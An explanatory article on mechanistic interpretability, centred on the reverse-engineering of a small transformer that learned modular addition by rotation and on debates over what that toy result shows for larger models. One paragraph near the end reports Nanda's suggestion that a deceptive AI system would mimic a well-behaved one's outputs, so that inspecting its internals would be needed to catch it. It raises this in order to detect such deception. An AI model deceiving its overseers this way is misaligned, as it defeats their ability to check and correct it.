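# How toy-model interpretability successes shaped optimism about ambitious reverse-engineering

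## What it means to reverse-engineer a neural network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and activations to explain how it produces its behaviour. Its most demanding goal, ambitious reverse-engineering, is a complete or near-complete account of the algorithms inside a network. In 2022 and 2023 researchers came close to such an account for one very small network, which adds whole numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap round at 113 as hours wrap round at 12 on a clock. It was a toy model, a small network that researchers train on an artificial task so that they can study all of it. Many people nevertheless took the result as a sign that neural networks in general could be reverse-engineered in the same way, perhaps even frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. How far the result supports that hope depends a good deal on what counts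 as reverse-engineering a network.

### The parts of a transformer

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. During training, an optimiser starts with random weights and slightly adjusts all of them, many thousands of times, to reduce the network's errors on its training examples. Nobody chooses an individual weight or writes down what it is for. The calculation runs in stages called layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer before. These intermediate results, which depend on the input, are called activations.

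The most important networks here are transformers, the design behind modern language models. *Transformers for software engineers*, an explainer by a member of the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, describes one with the dimensions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 50,000) and looks up a starting list of 12,288 numbers for each token. Then 96 blocks update these lists in turn, adding to their values rather than overwriting them.

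Each block has an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Only attention moves information between positions in the text. An attention head scores the current token and the earlier ones for relevance, then brings in a weighted mix of what their lists hold. The MLP layer processes each position separately and, at this model size, has 49,152 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the list, applies a simple non-linear function, and adds a fixed pattern back to the list, scaled by the result. After the last block, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

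Anyone who has the weights can print out every number in this process, but the numbers have no labels, and GPT-3 has 175 billion weights.

### Features, circuits and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (a weighted combination of neurons). The leading example in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) is the curve detector. In InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, certain neurons respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover all orientations.

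A circuit is a set of connected network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, neurons that detect curves get their input partly from cruder curve detectors in an earlier layer. The weights on those connections are laid out in the shape of a curve, positive where the earlier detector has a matching orientation and negative where it has the opposite one. Someone who knows what the neurons at both ends represent can interpret the weights between them.

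The definition of a feature is less settled than the example makes it seem. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022, Olah criticized the obvious definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". If a feature must be a property people can articulate, the definition excludes anything a network represents that people do not understand.

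Features would be easy to find if each had a neuron to itself. Often they don't. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, to the fronts of cars and to cat legs, and when a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds another neuron with five, a single weight stands for 25 connections at once. Olah and colleagues traced one case to its origin. InceptionV1 builds a clean car detector in one layer, then in the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition: the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, so that features share neurons. The geometry allows it, because a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. The sharing does little harm so long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. (The main later tool for undoing the mixture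 is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.)

A convincing reading of the weights can still be wrong, so researchers test it by ablation, removing or replacing part of a network to see whether its behaviour depends on that part. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* that the modular addition network turns numbers into rotations at a few particular frequencies. Performance fell to chance when they ablated those frequencies and improved slightly when they ablated the other 95% of frequencies.

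Observation alone is weaker evidence than intervention. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property, can show that information is present, but it doesn't show that the network uses that information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word they spell from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word.

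Ablations test faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network actually computes. An explanation can predict the right outputs and still be unfaithful if the network computes them in a different way. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that faithfulness is well defined, but their argument rests on the hypothesis that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Much of the disagreement between optimists and sceptics is about whether large networks contain such explanations.

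### Source code and binaries

Programmers write source code with named variables and comments. A compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions without the comments and usually without the names. A reverse engineer who has only the binary tries to turn it back into something readable. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described mechanistic interpretability as doing the same to a transformer. In Olah's version of the analogy, the weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, activations to the program's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

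He used the comparison to answer a worry about size. The number of possible inputs to a network grows exponentially with input length, so nobody will ever understand a language model by going through its inputs. Nobody understands an operating system that way either. Reverse engineers can understand one because its code is a finite description of what it does on all inputs, and a network's weights are also a finite description, even when there are hundreds of billions of them. The comparison also led him to expect that reverse-engineering a network would be at least as hard as taking apart a large, complicated program, and that it wouldn't yield a short answer. He excluded toy networks because they have so few possible inputs that they can easily be fully understood "by dodging the problem".

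Reverse-engineering a neural network differs from reverse-engineering a compiled program in two ways. A compiled program normally comes from source code that a person wrote, so a readable version exists or once did, but a trained network has no such original. The whole network may have a compact description in human terms, or only part of it may, with the rest made up of many small adjustments that happened to help on the training data. Also, most bytes in a computer's memory hold one thing each, while in a network with superposition a single neuron can help represent several unrelated features.

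### What "fully understood" could mean

Nanda and colleagues wrote that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm in their addition network. The phrase can mean at least three things, and a network can be reverse-engineered in one sense but not in another.

Reverse-engineering a neural network might mean accounting for every weight. Elhage and colleagues did this, in a sense, for transformers with a single attention layer and no MLP layer. They multiplied out the weight matrices to rewrite the whole model as tables of rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". These rules are readable, and they explain a flaw that would otherwise look baffling. A head that promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also promote "keep … in bay", because the model stores which current words make the head attend to "keep" separately from which next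 words "keep" makes more likely. But with a vocabulary of 50,000, a single table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding to that of someone looking at a giant linear regression or a large database, where no algorithmic mystery remains but there is far too much for anyone to hold in their head. Millière and Buckner go further, arguing that one could in principle write out any language model as one enormous composite function, correct in every detail, without explaining why it behaves as it does.

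Reverse-engineering a network might also mean finding an explanation that reproduces its behaviour. Olah and colleagues set the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, using only their understanding of how the original worked, and their version behaved much like the original. Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of the addition network with the matching parts of their formula, and performance held up or improved. An explanation is unlikely to pass this test by luck, but it can pass and still be incomplete. The curve circuit contained many smaller weights whose role Olah and colleagues did not understand. Where the addition formula improved performance, the network must have been doing something that the formula left out.

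People worried about safety usually want to meet a third standard, which is that the account lets them answer any question about the network without a new research project. They might ask, for example, whether some kind of input would make it give dangerous advice. Neither of the other standards guarantees this. Tables with billions of entries contain the answer somewhere, but finding it may be difficult, and a formula that matches the network on every input tried so far may fail on the next one. For addition modulo 113, a computer can check the formula on all 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10<sup>47</sup> sequences of just ten tokens, far too many to check.

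Not everyone in the field aims for this. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post defending the ambitious programme, gives its goal as fully understanding how neural networks work. Pragmatic interpretability aims for results on concrete tasks tied to safety, even if understanding remains partial. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists its typical tools as probes and steering (adding or subtracting a direction in a network's activations to change behaviour), with feedback from proxy tasks. These are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a safety goal on future ones. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that his team at Google DeepMind had moved to this approach. Researchers may use the same probe under either programme. If the probe reliably detects when a model gives answers it has reason to "know"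 are false, a pragmatic project has succeeded, while an ambitious one still has to find out what the probe is detecting.

### The field before 2022

Most people who considered the question regarded neural networks as black boxes. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a Stanford page, disputes a stronger view, held by some sceptics, that faithful explanations grow more complex along with the systems they explain, until they are useless to people. It argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to understand.

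The Circuits work on image models was the best evidence for optimism. In 2020 Olah and colleagues put forward three claims, which they labelled speculative: that features are the basic units of networks, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form in different networks (universality). They gave seven separate lines of argument for curve detectors, but described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. It was mainly that curve detectors and one other low-level feature kept turning up in several image models. They also wrote that they had only begun to explore a single vision model.

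Language models proved harder to reverse-engineer. Elhage and colleagues studied only transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, attention heads that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever came after it. Induction heads carry out a recognisable algorithm, unlike the tables that described the one-layer models. But the researchers had left out the MLP layers partly because they had made little progress in understanding them, and they called this a major weakness of the work. *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, a response to a funder's call for interpretability proposals, said there were very few deeply understood examples outside low-level vision. Fully reverse-engineering a transformer with its MLP layers, even a very small one, would have been a notable result.

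### Grokking

The task that supplied such a network came from research on a different question, why networks generalise when they have enough weights to memorise their training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in the gaps in tables of arithmetic. For an operation such as division modulo 97, they wrote out every equation, trained the network on a random subset and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol that showed neither its digits nor its order, so the network could learn about the numbers only from the equations containing them. The transformers had two layers and about 400,000 weights, excluding embeddings.

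The network trained on half the division table and got nearly all its training equations right in under 1,000 optimisation steps. Its accuracy on the equations it had not seen barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and approached 100% only at close to a million. For most of that time, the network seemed to have simply memorised its training equations. Power and colleagues called the late jump in accuracy grokking.

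Grokking was strongest when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise at all; with more data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Near the lower limit, on a table of permutations of five objects, removing 1% of the training data increased the median training time needed to generalise by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, more than halved the data the network needed compared with most of the alternatives tested. On some tables, including *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the entries. *Omnigrok* (2022) later produced grokking on images, film reviews and molecules, but in a somewhat non-standard set-up and usually in a milder form.

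Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learnt modular addition. When they joined each number to the number 8 greater, the line followed a circle. They did not work out what algorithms their networks had learnt, but the plot showed visible structure in a network small enough to take apart, trained on a problem whose mathematics is old and well understood.

### Five claims a solved toy model might support

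If someone reverse-engineers such a network and finds an algorithm that a person can read, the finding is relevant to at least five different claims, but more relevant to some than to others.

1. Networks can contain readable algorithms. One clear case is enough to establish this, against anyone who thinks trained weights are always a tangle.
2. Our methods find those algorithms. A success helps, but less when the researchers already know the mathematics of the task, and one also wants to see the methods reject an explanation that is wrong.
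3. Other networks learn the same algorithms. This takes comparison across many networks. Olah and colleagues thought that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features; if it mostly failed, they would have to study a handful of important models one at a time.
4. The methods scale. A toy model offers little direct evidence here, because its small set of inputs removes the difficulty that makes large models hard. Labour counts too: Friedman, Wettig and Chen, in *Learning Transformer Programs*, complained that reverse-engineering transformers took considerable manual effort and still fell short of complete, faithful descriptions.
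5. The resulting account is complete enough for safety. An explanation can cover nearly everything a model does and miss the rare behaviour that someone most needed to know about, so the size of the unexplained remainder matters less than what might be in it.

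## The small network whose modular addition was explained

Power and colleagues had not worked out what algorithms their grokking networks learnt. Nanda and Lieberum explained the one for modular addition in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022). Lieberum had found that a single-layer transformer was enough for grokking, and had noticed that its activations rose and fell periodically as the input numbers changed. Nanda then worked out the algorithm. They published a fuller version with Lawrence Chan, Jess Smith and Jacob Steinhardt in 2023, adding checks on networks with different random starting weights, sizes and moduli.

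### The network and its training

The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed has one block. Its input is three tokens: a number *a*, a number *b* and an equals sign. Each number is an arbitrary symbol, as in the earlier grokking experiments, and the network looks up a list of 128 values for each one. An attention layer with four heads brings information about *a* and *b* to the position of the equals sign. An MLP layer with 512 neurons then processes that information, and the network outputs 113 logits, one for each possible answer. The neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network has a little over 220,000 weights. GPT-3 has more than 750,000 times as many.

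Nanda and colleagues used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,830, for training and kept the rest for testing. Each training step used all the training pairs, so one epoch (one pass through the training data) was a single step. They set weight decay to 1 and the learning rate to 0.001, and trained for 40,000 epochs. The network soon answered all its training pairs correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. The experiment is small. *Grokking on modular addition*, a replication with the same modulus, data fraction and number of epochs, takes about 21 minutes on one graphics processor, or roughly three hours without one.

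### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to 112 can be placed around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Turning the hand by the angle for *a* and then by the angle for *b* adds the two numbers. Because full turns don't change where the hand ends up, the sum wraps round at 113 without an extra step.

The numbers can be spaced around the circle in more than one way. For any whole number *k*, called the frequency, the number *a* can go at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. At frequency 1, the numbers go round the circle once, in order. At frequency 14, each number is about 45 degrees past the one before, and the sequence goes round 14 times before returning to its starting point. Adding angles gives the right answer at every frequency.

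The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine. Getting these is easy, even though it sounds like the hard part. Since the network looks up each number in a table, the table can simply contain cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*) for every *a*. It then has to combine the two angles, using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

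This is harder for a neural network, because each term multiplies a value that depends on *a* by one that depends on *b*. A network mostly takes weighted sums, and no weighted sum of its inputs is a product of them. The attention and MLP layers, which do more than take weighted sums, together do the multiplication.

Finally, the network scores each candidate answer *c* by turning the hand back by the angle for *c*:

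cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

For a given *c*, cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) are constants, so the network can store them as fixed weights and compute this step with only a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer, because the hand is then back at zero. Nanda and colleagues named the method Fourier multiplication, and later papers call it the Clock.

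A smaller example, with modulus 5, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and frequency 1, shows the whole calculation. Neighbouring numbers are 72 degrees apart. The number 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59. The number 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95. The identities give a cosine of (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81 for the combined angle, and a sine of (−0.59 × 0.31) + (−0.81 × −0.95) = 0.59. Those are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, the angle for the number 2. The scores for *c* = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81. The highest score is for 2, which is correct because 3 + 4 = 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5.

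### Why one frequency is not enough

With a modulus of 5, the correct answer scores 0.69 higher than the nearest wrong answers. With a modulus of 113, the margin almost disappears. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, because 8 steps of 14 make 112, one short of a full turn. Choosing another frequency doesn't help, because 113 is prime and every frequency therefore puts some wrong answer next to the correct one on the circle.

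But different frequencies put different wrong answers there. The network uses five frequencies (*k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds their scores. If all five count equally, the totals are as follows.

| Frequency | Right answer | Wrong by 8 | Wrong by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
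| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

An answer that is off by 8 scores almost as high as the right answer at frequencies 14 and 42, but its negative score at frequency 35 nearly cancels one of those scores. With all the frequencies combined, the strongest wrong answer is the one off by 16, and its total is only about half that of the right answer. The margin between the two is 2.41, compared with about 0.0015 for a single frequency. A network with one frequency could still pick the right answer, but to give it a probability near 1, the network would have to multiply its scores by thousands. That requires large weights, which weight decay penalises.

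### The evidence that the network works this way

This method could be correct for modular addition without being the one the network uses. The evidence that the network does use it relies on the Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Any list of 113 numbers is exactly equal to some combination of a constant and the sine and cosine waves at 56 frequencies, so being able to rewrite the values this way is not evidence by itself. It would be surprising, however, if nearly all the waves had a size close to zero.

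Nanda and colleagues found only six sizeable frequencies in the lookup table for the input numbers, and later parts of the network made significant use of just five of them, the key frequencies. The same periodic patterns appear throughout the network. For example, one attention head's pattern repeats at frequency 35, and the first neuron in the MLP layer repeats at frequency 42. Written as waves in both inputs, *a* and *b*, the logits could have 12,769 components, but only twenty are large, and these are the products of sines and cosines at the five key frequencies.

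Periodicity suggests rotation but does not show that the network applies the trigonometric identities. To test this, Nanda and colleagues examined the 113-by-512 matrix of weights that turns neuron activations into logits. They approximated it using just ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, leaving a residual under 0.55% of the size of the original. They then projected the neuron activations onto each of the ten corresponding directions. At frequency 14, the direction that should carry cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) contained 44.6 times cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) and −43.6 times sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). The identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and nothing in the fitting procedure forced this. Across the ten directions, the predicted wave explained between 93% and 98% of the variance.

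The same formula can be tested on the network's final output, which has 113 logits for each of the 12,769 pairs, or over 1.4 million numbers. A weighted sum of five cosines, with only five coefficients to fit, explained 95% of the variance in these logits.

A simple formula, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency, explains more than 85% of the variance in each of 433 of the 512 neurons. These neurons fall into groups by frequency. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group, for example, affect the logits almost only through waves at that frequency. Two of the four attention heads multiply waves together, while the other two seem only to amplify the values from the lookup table.

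Nanda and colleagues finished with ablations and measured their effect as a change in loss. The loss is close to zero when the network assigns the right answer a probability close to 1, while guessing evenly among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Replace 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
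| Keep only the cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Delete every wave in the logits except the key frequencies | 7.24 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Replace the logits with the sum of five cosines | 4.7 × 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 1.19 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| Delete those ten directions and keep the rest | 5.27 |

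Most of these changes lower the loss, sometimes by more than two thirds, but the changes are small in absolute terms. A single wrong answer among the 12,769 pairs would raise the average loss to at least 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, so in every row but the last the network still gets everything right and only its confidence changes, in the seventh decimal place or beyond. The last two rows are much stronger evidence, because they show that ten of the 512 directions are enough for perfect accuracy and that the other 502 alone do worse than guessing.

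One part of the account is approximate because Nanda and colleagues ignored a route that lets the network pass information around the MLP layer. Removing this route left accuracy unchanged but roughly tripled or quadrupled the loss, depending on how they removed it. They judged that acceptable because the original loss was so small.

### How the algorithm formed

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, they could look for them in versions saved earlier in training, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss after deleting every wave in the logits except the constant and the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do with the rotation algorithm alone. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so this deletion should barely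 affect a network that has only memorised but badly damage one that relies on rotation.

Until about epoch 1,400, training loss and excluded loss fell together while test loss and restricted loss stayed high. The network was memorising the training data without using the frequencies it would later depend on.

From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the network kept changing even though the ordinary curves, including accuracy, were flat. Excluded loss rose, which means the network was relying increasingly on the key frequencies even for pairs it had already memorised. Restricted loss and the total size of the weights began to fall. Nanda and colleagues called this phase circuit formation.

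During cleanup, the last phase (epochs 9,400 to 14,000), test loss dropped suddenly, the weights shrank quickly, and the remaining structure became concentrated in a few frequencies. The memorised answers had been distorting the scores for pairs outside the training set, so to perform well on the test set, the network had to both learn the rotation algorithm and lose what it had memorised. Weight decay drove this loss because rotation gives the same answers with smaller weights than memorisation.

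On this account, the sudden jump in accuracy comes at the end of a gradual change. This rules out an earlier suggestion that a network wanders at random among solutions that fit the training data until it finds one that generalises. Nanda and Lieberum could already see the lookup table concentrating on a few frequencies at epoch 7,000, about 2,000 epochs before test performance changed. But the change was not perfectly smooth. In the 2022 post they described an abrupt improvement in restricted loss itself, starting around epoch 8,000, with test loss improving slightly later. Nanda also wrote that he was confident about the algorithm but less sure of his explanation for how and why it developed.

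Later work supports the role given to weight decay. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) took networks that had just finished memorising and either froze the overall size of their weights or switched off weight decay. None of these six runs grokked, while all three unaltered runs did. Nanda and colleagues had also seen no grokking without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions during training). Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay.

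### Other networks on the same task

The five frequencies are specific to one training run. In four more runs with different random starting weights, Nanda and colleagues found the same algorithm, but each network used a different set of three or four key frequencies. All five networks finished memorising by around epoch 1,400 but grokked at different times.

Grokking was sensitive to the training setup. The network had not generalised after 40,000 epochs when it was trained on 10% or 20% of the pairs. It generalised at once when trained on 60% or more, without the delay that defines grokking. Networks trained with a modulus of 53 generalised only after the researchers raised weight decay to 5. With a modulus of 401, the researchers could not produce grokking at any weight decay they tried, because the network went straight to the general solution.

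Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network they had trained with weight decay, and that generalised, used some version of Fourier multiplication, but their own figures fit that description much better for some networks than for others. For most of these networks, the sum of cosines explained between 84% and 99% of the variance in the logits, but for one, trained on 80% of the pairs, it explained only 64%. In the networks trained with dropout, the lookup tables were not concentrated in a few frequencies. Other researchers soon described a related but different algorithm, the Pizza, in similar networks.

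### What the account left out

Even in the main network, the one-frequency formula did not fit 79 of the 512 neurons well. The ablation that replaced the other neurons with formulas left those 79 unchanged.

The multiplication step was also only partly explained. Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain the required products, but not why a layer that adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero should come so close to multiplying. Nanda and Lieberum called the details "highly convoluted". *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later offered an explanation in which the layer approximates an integral.

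It was also unclear why the network settled on these frequencies, or why it used five. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly answers this for simpler networks without attention. It proves that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that the one that starts out largest and best aligned wins, which depends on the random starting weights. But in the paper's main example, with a modulus of 23, the neurons together covered all 11 available frequencies. The result therefore explains how a neuron gets its frequency, but not why the network for modulus 113 kept only five of 56.

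Nanda and Lieberum also noted that they had not investigated a second, smaller change in the network at around epoch 43,000, after the main analysis stops, or interpreted the memorising circuit.

The account also gave no way to tell in advance when a network will grok, which Nanda and colleagues acknowledged. Restricted and excluded loss improve before test accuracy does, but no particular value of either signals that the jump is about to happen, and calculating them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. (Nanda and colleagues mention a variant that tries all 56 frequencies and takes the largest effect. It still works only for this task.)

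There has been progress on timing since. Truong and colleagues give a formula for the delay between memorising and generalising:

delay ≈ log(*V*<sub>mem</sub> / *V*<sub>★</sub>) / (2*κηλ*)

Here *V*<sub>mem</sub> is the sum of the squared weights when the network finishes memorising, *V*<sub>★</sub> is the level that sum must fall to before test accuracy jumps, *η* is the learning rate and *λ* is the weight decay. The correction factor *κ* has to be measured for each architecture, and is about 0.24 for one-layer transformers. According to the formula, halving weight decay should roughly double the delay. After calibration on one combination of settings, the formula predicted the delay in 26 other runs with an average error of 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Runs with identical settings differ by about 20%, so it would be hard to do much better. The evidence comes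 only from small algorithmic tasks. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) gives a different law for the timing and makes the same claim to be the first.

Some settings don't reliably produce a delay to predict. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that the range of model sizes that consistently grok narrows as the modulus grows. For moduli 193, 197 and 199, no sampled size showed a delay in all ten runs, which is consistent with the failure to produce grokking at modulus 401.

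The formula that predicts when the network will start using the rotation algorithm draws little on the reverse-engineering that uncovered the algorithm. Its inputs are the training settings and the overall size of the weights, so someone who had never heard of the algorithm could use it.

### Why this task was favourable

Nanda and colleagues offered the work as a proof of concept and acknowledged its limits. The analysis took a lot of manual effort. The task needs only one circuit, while larger models use many bigger circuits for much harder tasks. The two progress measures apply only to small networks on this one problem. They wrote that it was unclear whether the approach would scale enough to explain much of a large model's behaviour, or whether all of that behaviour has an explanation people could understand. Nanda later said that mechanistic interpretability was "unusually easy" on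 this problem, and that his techniques were very specific to modular addition and not much use on real models.

One reason the network was easy to explain is that it has few enough possible inputs to test them all. The Fourier analysis of the logits requires the network's output for every pair of numbers, and so does the claim that an ablation leaves every answer correct.

The right answer is also known for every input, as is the rule that produces it, so Nanda and colleagues only had to find out how the network computed the answer. With a language model, researchers may describe the behaviour wrongly or incompletely, and a good explanation of the wrong behaviour can then look like a success.

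Familiar mathematics also helped. Waves that repeat every 113 steps are the natural way to describe functions of numbers that wrap round at 113, so once Lieberum had seen periodic activations, the tools to use were obvious. Nanda says he did not think of the algorithm until he found it in the weights, though, which makes it less likely that he was reading his own expectations into them. Still, when he needed a basis in which the network looked simple, mathematicians had already developed one, and nobody has an equivalent for sarcasm or legal reasoning.

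The network also had plenty of spare capacity. Its lookup table gives each number 128 values, and there are only 113 numbers, so in principle each number could have its own direction. The five frequencies share 512 neurons. The network therefore had little need for superposition, and most of its neurons did deal with a single frequency. Nanda and Lieberum pointed out that a language model, by contrast, can always use spare capacity to do slightly better at its task, so it has to use its weights efficiently.

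Finally, training simplified the network before anyone examined it. By epoch 14,000, weight decay had removed most of what the network had memorised, leaving one dominant algorithm to find. At epoch 1,400 the network had the same number of weights and already answered every training pair correctly, but nobody had explained how it did so at that stage.

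## What researchers said the result showed

Mechanistic interpretability rests on the claim that neural networks learn algorithms that people can recover and understand. Near the top of their 2022 post, Nanda and Lieberum drew their broadest conclusion, that the addition network was a proof of concept for this claim.

The rest of Nanda's post is more mixed. He had worked with Olah's team at Anthropic before he started the project, and he wrote that the work "reinforces my belief that the circuits agenda is possible at all". His answer to whether grokking matters for large models was "Probably not", because a model such as GPT-3 rarely sees the same text twice. He also admitted that he began the project on holiday because he got hooked on the puzzle, and that he only came up with reasons why it mattered for AI safety afterwards.

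For thousands of epochs, the addition network answered its training pairs correctly while it moved from memorised answers to rotation. Its training loss barely changed, so the loss didn't show which method it was using, but Nanda could tell by looking inside. He suggested that a deceptive AI system would raise the same problem, since it would have an incentive to give the same answers as a well-behaved one. The comparison is fair but limited, because someone checking a model for deception may lack two advantages that were available with the addition network. Anyone could have distinguished its two methods by trying pairs from outside the training set, and Nanda already knew what the finished algorithm looked like when he went back to search for it.

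A commenter under the post called it some of the most significant alignment work of recent years (alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend). Nanda thanked him but said he wouldn't count it as significant alignment work.

### Two versions of an abstract

In the conference version of their 2023 paper's abstract, Nanda and colleagues describe their result as showing that "it is possible to fully reverse engineer trained networks", and add that this kind of work can greatly help researchers to understand training. The preprint's abstract has no such sentence and ends with the finding that grokking is the result of a gradual change. In the preprint's conclusion, Nanda and colleagues call the work a proof of concept for using mechanistic interpretability to understand emergent behaviour, meaning abilities that appear abruptly as models grow or train for longer.

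Both abstracts include the claim to have fully reverse-engineered "the algorithm learned by these networks". The conference version adds a sentence about trained networks that does not mention their size or task. Read strictly, that sentence means only that a trained network can be fully reverse-engineered. One example is enough to make this true, provided that "fully" can describe a network in which 79 of the 512 neurons did not fit the formula well. But readers could easily take the sentence as a claim about neural networks in general, especially if they read only the abstract.

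Neither version records exactly what the researchers believed. While the paper was under review, Nanda recorded an interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, which came out in February 2023. He said that preparing the paper for submission had meant thinking hard about "crafting a narrative". The researchers chose a narrative about measures that track progress towards a sudden change. Nanda found it less compelling than others they could have told, but thought it suited academic conventions better.

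### Nanda's review of his own work

Around the end of 2023, Nanda posted a review of the work under the original post. He was proud of it and thought its main impact was "proving that mechanistic interpretability is actually possible", because he had recovered a non-trivial and unexpected algorithm from a trained network. In the same passage, he wrote that real models are far more complicated, and that even this one had some details he and his colleagues did not fully understand.

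He also claimed a large effect on field-building, that is, on drawing people and attention to mechanistic interpretability. He said this was hard to measure, but gave some data:

- The paper had more than 100 citations in less than a year.
- He named four papers he liked that built substantially on it or drew on its results.
- His announcement on Twitter got about 1,000 likes and 300,000 views.
- It was the joint first paper on mechanistic interpretability at a top machine learning conference.
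- At least one researcher he had mentored through MATS, a training programme for people entering AI safety, said that he had joined the field because of it.

Nanda himself discounted some of this. He called a decent chunk of the citations "semi-fake", because the citing authors needed a standard reference to show that the field existed and this paper had become one. He cared more about how many papers would not exist without it. He also guessed that less than half of the field-building benefit came from publishing at the conference, and that going viral had mattered much more. Likes, views and citations measure attention, which people can give a result without changing their minds. Only the last of the five items is about a person who says the work changed what he did, and it comes second-hand.

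Nanda wasn't sure that all this recruitment was good. He thought it plausible that, at the margin, some alignment effort should shift from mechanistic interpretability to other approaches. He still favoured building the field, partly because people are often much better suited to one kind of research than another, and partly because many of the people it attracts come for reasons unrelated to alignment, so the field isn't drawing them away from other safety work.

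He was most critical of how other people used the result. He wrote that they often got too excited and underestimated how much harder it would be to reverse-engineer a real model than the addition network, even a language model with one layer. Work on small algorithmic tasks seemed to him "largely played out", and he doubted that another demonstration would have much value. On this view, the addition network was good evidence that networks can contain readable algorithms, but researchers could only learn whether the methods would work on language models by trying them on language models.

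### "Completely doable"

When Filan asked near the end of the AXRP interview whether he had missed any questions, Nanda said they had never discussed whether the whole project was absurdly ambitious, or whether networks were just not interpretable. His short answer was that it "seems completely doable", though his longer answer was much more cautious.

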